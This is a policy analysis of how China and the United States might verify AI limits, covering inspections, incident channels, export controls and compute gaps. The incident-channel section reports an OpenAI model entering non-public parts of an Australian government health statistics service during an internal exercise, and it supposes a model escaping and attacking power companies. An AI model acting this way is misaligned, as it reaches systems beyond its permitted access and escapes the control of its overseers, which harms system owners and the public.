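One remedy is to limit every large training run, or a country's total compute, whatever its purpose. The planning model would then count in the same way as the chatbot. Koopmanschap and Barten describe such agreements, which require inspectors to verify all compute above a threshold. Their analysis leaves out sovereignty objections, but these would be severe here because inspections would have to include the PLA's data centres.

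Inspectors would still have to check the declared uses of chips and rule out undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think rivals could eventually do both without seeing each other's models or data, but much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet.

The loophole is that compute is a poor measure of military danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that compute and danger may be more closely related in military systems than in AI generally, but offers this as a hypothesis. The Harpy drone, which has been finding its own targets since the 1990s, is an obvious exception. Another is that the PLA could adapt DeepSeek-V3 with a tiny fraction of the compute that any plausible limit would allow. A country could also use its whole allowance for weapons. A limit on total compute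 would therefore suit an agreement about very powerful models much better than one about military AI.

### Exempting declared military work

Governments usually leave military AI out of their own laws. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions in many other places. Negotiators would probably choose the same exclusion.

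China already accepts civilian-only inspection in one field. Since 1989 it has let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect nuclear facilities that it chooses to offer, as do the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency can confirm that nuclear material has not gone missing from those facilities. It cannot conclude that China is making no bombs, and it doesn't have to, because the treaty lets China have them. Inspecting only civilian facilities would leave a gap in an AI agreement meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, because a model built by an army would be just as dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that most policy goals need some assurance that all the relevant actors are following the rules.

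If the company in the example could exempt any job by calling it military, it could train whatever it liked at night. Negotiators could make such relabelling harder by exempting buildings instead of jobs, so that no chip served both military and civilian customers. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and think countries could arrange this in one or two years. China would have to reverse part of its fusion policy to separate them.

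Exempt buildings would also need a limit on their chips. The banned run takes 29,000 H100-days, so to make it last at least a year, each country could exempt no more than about 80 H100s (29,000 ÷ 365). If the agreement allowed training runs ten times larger, each country could exempt about 800. Neither limit would be enough for an army that wanted to train its own frontier model, and a higher limit would let it train the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent.

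### Managed access to shared buildings

The third possibility is to let inspectors into shared buildings under rules like those for chemical plants, with the military's racks of chips covered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets. It notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s because they feared losing such secrets, so resistance would come from companies as well as armies.

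Anything the host covers during an inspection might contain a violation. At a chemical site, inspectors can test the drains, and the nearest equivalent in a data centre is to measure the power supply. The two countries could agree that covered racks may run models but not train them, and fit probes to the power supply to check. Inspectors would then learn whether the PLA was training models or running them, without learning what the work was about.

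Gargiulo and Kulp tested this situation by trying to disguise training as inference in four ways. Their improved classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. The fourth mixed small updates to a few added parameters with long stretches of ordinary use, and the classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but a government could look for disguises the researchers had not thought of. The four disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which would seriously hinder a company building a frontier model but would hardly matter to an army making small changes to a model it had downloaded.

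## Government talks between China and the United States on AI, 2024–2026

Chinese and American officials have talked about AI several times since 2024, but there is no public sign that they have discussed inspecting each other's data centres. They have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, though neither step lets one government check what the other is doing.

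### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how the delegations differed. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety. China seemed to want the talks mainly to steady its relations with the United States, while the Americans wanted to discuss specific risks.

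The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by China", and the Chinese objected to American controls on AI chips. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, a position the United States did not endorse. The delegations exchanged views on risks but issued no joint statement and announced nothing that anyone could later check.

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on such a limit. CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) repeats the Chinese version of the statement, which is very close to the American one. In the Chinese version, the leaders also promise to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

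This promise required little of either country, and nobody could easily check it. Even an inspector who saw a nuclear command centre would not learn whether an officer would question a computer's warning in a real crisis. But the two governments published much the same commitment, which they have not always done since.

### The Beijing and Washington summits, 2026

After Geneva, formal talks on AI risks stopped for two years. Trump and Xi revived the idea when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, although the White House had not yet formally announced one. Trump sounded lukewarm, telling Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was keener, saying the two countries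 would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists.

Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but they seem to have taken four months to start. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under their trade talks in September, during a round in the United States. CCTV News reported that Bessent led the American side and He Lifeng, a vice-premier, led the Chinese side.

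Trade officials had therefore taken over from diplomats. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and who would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, the *Beijing Daily* reported. The change has some advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and have the authority to make deals. But it also puts AI safety in the same talks as tariffs and soybeans, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI dialogue.

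Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the presidents agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ little in substance. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China called them the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new name. China did not use it in its text.

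The presidents themselves disagreed more. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. According to the Chinese account quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the two countries can work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and "AI must be kept under human control". A few days later a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated the position China had taken in Geneva, that the United Nations should play a central role, according to Xinhua.

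### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Trump proposed closer cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

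The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that both presidents wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Xinhua's report refers only to human control of AI in general.

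Bessent may still be right, because the presidents could have agreed on this in conversation, and China has often said that people must control weapons. But an agreement that only one government has described is a weak basis for complaint if the other appears to break it.

Bessent's wording is also loose. He spoke first of "any" military decisions and then of a "major military operation". If only major operations need human involvement, a general could approve a campaign and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. China's own 2021 principles require that a person be able to stop a weapon, but someone can be "involved" without having that ability.

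| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision | The same |
| Name of the talks, September 2026 | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent: humans must be involved in major ones | Not mentioned in Xinhua's report |

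It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date on 17 November. A week later, Gilad Abiri still described it in the Chinese business magazine *Caixin* as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have published a list of participants or a result since then. Officials may have met quietly, as they did on nuclear risks earlier in the year, or the meeting may have been delayed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff issues to settle.

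These summits make it hard to describe China simply as the reluctant party. Xi asked for coordination and human control, while Trump opposed global rules. But American officials proposed the incident channel, according to Lonergan, and the most concrete agenda also came from Washington. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

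China was thus more willing than the United States to endorse general principles. Nobody knows which of them would be more reluctant to accept inspections, because neither has publicly proposed any. The US government has a further reason to like talks without inspections. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value such talks for the insight they give into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who believed the weaker-side argument would worry about giving the United States that insight.

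### What the incident channel would carry

Bessent wants the channel to let each government promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running, but neither government seems to have confirmed this.

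One American incident shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for notifying the other country. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said this happened during an internal exercise and that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Because the system was Australian, it isn't obvious that the United States should have told China, but Chinese officials would surely want to know that such models could break into government systems.

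The other incident was military. CCTV recounts a CNN report that an AI tool misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, leading American forces to suspect that the ship was carrying nuclear material. They were preparing to board when an officer looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped produce it. If the ship had been Chinese, the incident might have caused another dispute like the one over the *Yinhe*. A quick explanation could have helped, but American officials would have had to admit their mistake to a rival.

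A government that reports an escaped model reveals how capable the model is and how poor the safeguards were, so both countries have a reason to keep quiet. Ford argues that the Chinese Communist Party fears admitting error, which suggests that China would find it especially hard to report a failure of its own.

Other countries could sometimes tell that China had failed to report an AI incident. If a Chinese model attacked American computers and China sent no warning, the United States would see the attack and might eventually trace it. But foreigners would probably never hear of an incident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory.

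A Chinese commentary gives this problem more weight than the official texts do. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the channel should not rest on verbal promises. It proposed that the governments define a "major risk" and then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for failing to report. This goes further than anything Bessent has described in public, but the commentary isn't government policy and it leaves open how anyone would discover that a report was missing.

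Without shared definitions, an alert could make matters worse. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack. If China said that one of its models had escaped and was damaging American power companies, American officials would have to decide within hours whether the warning was honest or a cover story. They would need to have agreed beforehand on what evidence China should supply.

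A more basic limitation, Abiri points out, is that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, but sees American policy as an obstacle.

### Confidence-building without limits

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures and should not count as arms control. They have no means of verification or enforcement, and they would leave both countries free to develop whatever AI they like. She thinks reducing the risk of accidental war is a realistic aim, because each country wants to win the AI competition but also worries about how AI could affect decisions about nuclear weapons.

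This seems right about the dialogue and the channel. The statements on human control differ a little because they promise restraint, but the channel would not make them easier to check.

The Cold War offers mixed evidence for the hope that confidence-building will lead to real limits later. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, after slow communications had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. They signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test that August, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The missile crisis probably led to both 1963 agreements and did more than the hotline to bring about the test ban. If so, China and the United States may need a serious scare before they accept limits on AI, whether or not they have a working channel.

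### China's record with hotlines

China has a poor record of answering calls in a crisis. In March 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao Zedong, but a Chinese operator refused to connect him. China and the United States set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. When American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade the next year, President Jiang Zemin would not speak to President Clinton for several days. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan Island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them.

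The Chinese and American defence ministries opened their own telephone line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

Chinese officials may leave American calls unanswered because they dare not say anything until the leadership has decided on a position, which takes time. Or China may stay silent on purpose. Some Chinese experts think that crisis rules make the United States more reckless, and on that view an unanswered call makes it more careful. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger.

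China has taken some difficult calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Li had good reason to listen because Milley was offering reassurance in private and asking for no concessions. China would probably be just as ready to receive a warning about an American AI model, but less likely to answer quickly if the United States called with an accusation about a Chinese one.

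A dispute over Taiwan could also interrupt the channel. China cancelled several military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In Shenzhen, Xi again told Trump that the United States should handle Taiwan correctly to avoid major trouble in the relationship. Both armed forces would rely most heavily on AI during a crisis over Taiwan, so a warning through the channel would matter most then.

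Regular use of a hotline might help. Operators on the line between Washington and Moscow exchange test messages every hour, so each side knows that someone is there. China and the United States could do the same, using specialists with standing permission to discuss technical facts. China's leaders could still order their specialists to stay silent, but the Americans could then recognise at once that the silence was deliberate.

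### What Chinese experts want

Most specialists who commented on the May summit wanted narrow cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises several of their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on testing, exercises based on imagined AI accidents, and agreement on terms. She shares LaRoche's worry that one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack.

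Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and having China and the United States agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command. He thinks a complete ban is unrealistic. This makes sense, because early-warning systems could use AI to sort sensor data without giving it any role in deciding whether to launch. But red lines would be even harder to verify than a ban, because inspectors would have to establish what the AI did, not just that it was there. Sun expects the difficulty of verification to slow progress on anything nuclear, so his red lines would probably start as declared limits.

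Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more guarded. She favours exchanging methods for testing models and reporting incidents, as long as both sides do it. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into a risk-assessment system that the United States alone had defined. She also warns against using safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchanges. Her conditions resemble China's position on the test ban, where it accepted shared sensors but opposed inspections based on American intelligence.

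None of these proposals would require foreign inspectors. But the two countries would have to agree on how to test a model and what counts as a dangerous result, which inspectors would also need to know.

### Chips in exchange for safety

China complained about chip controls in Geneva and will probably do so again whenever the United States asks for a serious commitment. American officials would then have to decide whether to offer access to chips in return. The argument for a trade is that the United States has little else that China wants as much. China accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out would have restricted its access to chemicals, and access to chips might be a similar incentive.

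The argument against trading chips for Chinese promises is that China could withdraw a promise in a day or break it secretly, but the United States could not get its chips back, and they would go on working for years. Better chips would also help China catch up in AI. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with this competition.

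The administration has not been entirely consistent on chip restrictions. In July 2025 Bessent described the curbs on Nvidia's H20 as something to bargain with in trade talks. He and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have since voiced different views on the restrictions, though Bessent played down their differences in November 2026.

Negotiators could reduce the risk by agreeing to deliver chips in instalments, and only to data centres that inspectors had visited. If China broke the agreement, it would lose the next instalment. Negotiators could also let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, because the owner can end a rental at any time, but in November the Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals too.

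A trade also depends on how much China still wants American chips. Bessent noted "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, and thought this was because China was trying to build its own. If he is right, the United States would gain little by offering more H200 licences. It would have to offer better chips or chipmaking machines, the things it least wants China to have.

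## Whether China is the weaker side in AI

China has far less computing power than the United States, and its best models are several months behind. It is roughly level in research and ahead in open-weight models, industrial robots and electricity supply. Chinese officials have long defended nuclear secrecy by arguing that openness exposes the weaker side. They could make the same argument about AI, but openness there would expose different things.

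### Where China trails

The gap is widest in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. These are outsiders' estimates. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because the data are opaque, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question as unanswered.

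China is even further behind in making chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute. Huawei is mainly short of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

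The gap between models is smaller and harder to measure. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did so well in a public ranking that Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse than the leading models at hacking.

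Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. A small percentage can still represent months of work. When Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, a gap of 8 points, or about 5% of a leading model's score, was equivalent to four months.

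By December the gap had widened again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model was in the top ten of an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to complex tasks that Chinese models do badly. But the best American score had also risen by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score had risen by one.

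All these comparisons use released models, so they miss whatever the developers are keeping to themselves.

### Where China is level or ahead

China and the United States have the most top AI researchers, according to a chart from *The Economist* in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). China produced 41% of top papers, according to Caixin's summary of the AI Index. The United States led in notable models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, *Fortune*, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having so many strong developers makes China's position less dependent on any one company.

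China leads in open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* named two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as recent examples of leading open-weight models, which it found to be four to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI had already noted that worldwide use of Chinese models rose rapidly in 2025. Despite this popularity, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

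China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and it needs the extra power because its chips are inefficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power for its equipment and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. The same power could run about 170,000 actual H100s. Cheap electricity can make up for this inefficiency, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

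Factories may be the best evidence that China is not the weaker side in AI. The AI Index ranks China first in robots, and *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) enthusiastically describes an American survey that found China strong in AI for the physical world. A limit on frontier models would barely affect most of this work.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
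| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Main chip designer's output in 2026, in H100s | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Best score on the Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | 65 | 47 |
| Notable models in the 2026 AI Index | 50 | 30 |
| Open-weight models | Behind | Ahead |
| Electricity generation | Less than half of China's | More than twice America's |

China is therefore the weaker side on the measures that an agreement about frontier models would be most likely to limit.

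### American export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened the controls a little in December 2025, when President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule, which requires a licence for each sale, could permit exports of up to a million chips. That would be a large addition to China's compute, since CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more than it could make itself until at least 2028.

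Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent noted after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that China's own chipmaking is "probably many years behind". Low demand for H200s doesn't mean that China has enough compute, because its government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and some companies could get better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad.

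In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Except for American companies, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

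The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, that many chips would take about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's 2024 model, V3. A Chinese developer could still rent enough chips for experiments, but would struggle to train a frontier model on them.

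The export control bureau, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Bessent runs the Treasury, so Chinese officials who discuss AI safety with him have reason to wonder how he would use anything they disclosed.

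### What disclosure would cost China

Disclosure would first reveal how well China has evaded these controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Even a single national total would remove most of that uncertainty. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. If China declared 1.5 million, American officials could conclude that about 300,000 were smuggled, and if it declared 2.8 million, that more than half were. The United States could use even a rough total of chips to decide whether to tighten its export controls, whereas a rough total of warheads does little to help an attacker.

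Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would not appear in a count of data centres in China. If an agreement covered these chips, China would have to name the foreign data centres its companies used, and American officials could check whether each had a licence.

China would also expose its chip industry's weak points. Epoch based its estimate of Huawei's output on guesses about four supplies of memory, including a stockpile of South Korean chips that Epoch expects to run out this year. Factory records would replace those guesses and show which supply mattered most, and the United States could then try to cut it off. This seems the most serious drawback for China because the damage could last for years. China would probably want relief from export controls before it showed anyone those records.

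A more familiar fear is that inspections could help someone sabotage a data centre. Satellites can already find big data centres, but inspectors inside one might learn how its cooling, power and networks fit together. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant that international inspectors visited regularly. Nobody has shown that the attackers used anything the inspectors learned, but a Chinese security official could reasonably cite the case as a reason to keep inspectors away from control systems.

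Disclosure would also show how far behind China is, which could hurt it either way. American negotiators might see no need to offer concessions if the gap turned out to be large, or might tighten the controls if it turned out to be small. China faced some of this pressure in 2026. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, a practice called distillation. Analysts thought that greater efficiency also explained the companies' progress.

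### Why the missile arithmetic does not carry over

These costs are real but mostly commercial. The nuclear version of the argument is about survival, because an attacker that knows where a small state's missiles are can destroy that state's ability to retaliate.

China has no stock of hidden AI weapons that must survive a first strike. A trained model is a file, and at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. It could be copied to another city in about nine minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Destroying the data centre that trained it would not destroy the model, and since DeepSeek has published the weights, there are copies all over the world.

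Chips are harder to replace than models, but losing some of them would not disarm China as losing a deterrent would. The Horinger data centre has about 4% of the compute that China had at the end of 2025. An attacker who destroyed it would slow Chinese developers down but risk a war with a nuclear power.

China has a military reason to hide how its forces use AI, but a much weaker one to hide how many chips Alibaba uses to train chatbots.

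Model weights are easier for an inspector to steal than a missile, because anyone with access to them might copy years of work onto a portable drive. This risk is greatest for the country with the best model, currently the United States.

### Why a trailing state might want checks

A limit on frontier models would bind the leader first. Suppose China and the United States agreed to cap training runs at the size of the one that produced the best American model. American developers would have to stop there, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached the cap. If China were seven months behind and kept up its pace, it would catch up in about seven months.

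Verified limits on AI would appeal more to China if the American lead seemed likely to grow. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has at least 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become permanent. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

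China could also want early warning of American breakthroughs. It can test an American model only after the developer offers it to the public. If an agreement required both countries to declare large training runs and test the results, Chinese officials might learn of a breakthrough months earlier. This information would be more useful to them than to the Americans, who can already download most of China's best models. China wanted shared monitoring data in the test ban talks for a similar reason.

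Joint checks would also give China equal status. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who wants proof of AI safety, complains that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that give American export controls "a respectable name". If China helped write the thresholds, it could make sure they applied to American companies too. China accepted chemical inspections under rules that were the same for everyone, and AI inspections on those terms would be easier to defend at home.

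### The danger of freezing the lag

A Chinese sceptic would answer that a limit could make a temporary lag permanent. How far this is true depends on what the agreement limits. If it stopped both countries from adding chips, the United States would keep about seven times as much compute as China. If it closed factories that monitors could not track, China might lose the industry it has been building to escape American controls. In 1922 Japan accepted a treaty that allowed it three tons of battleship for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

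A common ceiling on training runs would avoid setting a fixed ratio between the two countries, but it would not make them equal. With seven times the compute, the United States could run seven times as many copies of an equally good model. American developers would also keep whatever they had learned from training larger models before the ceiling took effect.

China's view of a limit would therefore depend on whether its leaders expected to catch up. Leaders who believed *China Daily*'s account of a shrinking gap would have little reason to stop competing. Epoch AI's forecast is much bleaker for China. It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Leaders who believed this forecast might prefer a limit to a race they expected to lose, as long as the limit came with access to chips.

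China might also play for time, as it seems to have done over the test ban, by discussing a limit while its developers catch up.

### The leader's secrets

The weaker-side argument implies that the United States should welcome openness about AI, because a strong country loses little by letting others see how much compute it has. American companies are open about some things, such as the huge data centres they announce to impress investors. Federal Reserve staff could chart clusters planned through 2030, but left China out because they knew too little about its projects.

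American developers are much more secretive about how they build their models. Fudan University, drawing on the AI Index, notes that major developers are disclosing less about their training data and model sizes. The average score on an index of developers' transparency has fallen from 58 to 40. Distillation gives American developers another reason for caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If a rival can learn from a model's answers alone, the model's developer will be very reluctant to show an inspector anything more.

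In AI, the argument holds fairly well for how many chips a country has, but almost reverses for how it uses them. The United States would lose little by revealing its number of chips, but revealing how it uses them would help China catch up. American agencies that use AI for intelligence or cyberattacks also have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. American companies and officials might object to inspections as strongly as China, and an agreement would have to protect American secrets as well as Chinese ones.

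### What to expect if China draws level

If China hides its compute because it is weak, it will probably publish more about its chips and factories as it catches up. It would have fewer smuggled chips to conceal, and American controls could do less damage to its suppliers. But a stronger China might be less willing to accept a limit on AI, because it would no longer need one to slow the United States.

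If China's models became stronger, China would probably become more secretive about them, whatever the reason for its secrecy in other areas, because it would have more worth copying. In an early sign of this, it began to consider restricting foreign access to its best models in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 made China's gap with the United States look very small. Fewer open-weight releases would therefore do little to show that China's secrecy was never due to weakness.

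If one-party rule is the main reason for China's secrecy, growing strength would change what China announces more than what it lets others check. The government might publish an impressive total for national compute, much as it shows off missiles at parades, but refuse to let foreigners verify it.

If China's secrecy came from an inherited preference, China should be closed about AI in general, including the areas where it leads. Its open-weight releases already count against that explanation. Johnston's harder version of Chinese strategic culture, in which China is restrained only while it is weak, implies that China might sign a limit while it was behind and abandon it after catching up.

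If Epoch AI is right, China is unlikely to match the United States in compute before 2030, so negotiators can't wait to see which of these predictions comes true. They could get some evidence sooner by offering China relief from some chip controls in return for a verified count of the chips at a few data centres. If China is secretive mainly because disclosure would help the United States enforce those controls, it should find the offer attractive. If it refused despite good assurances that the relief would last, a more likely explanation would be that the party wants to control what outsiders see.
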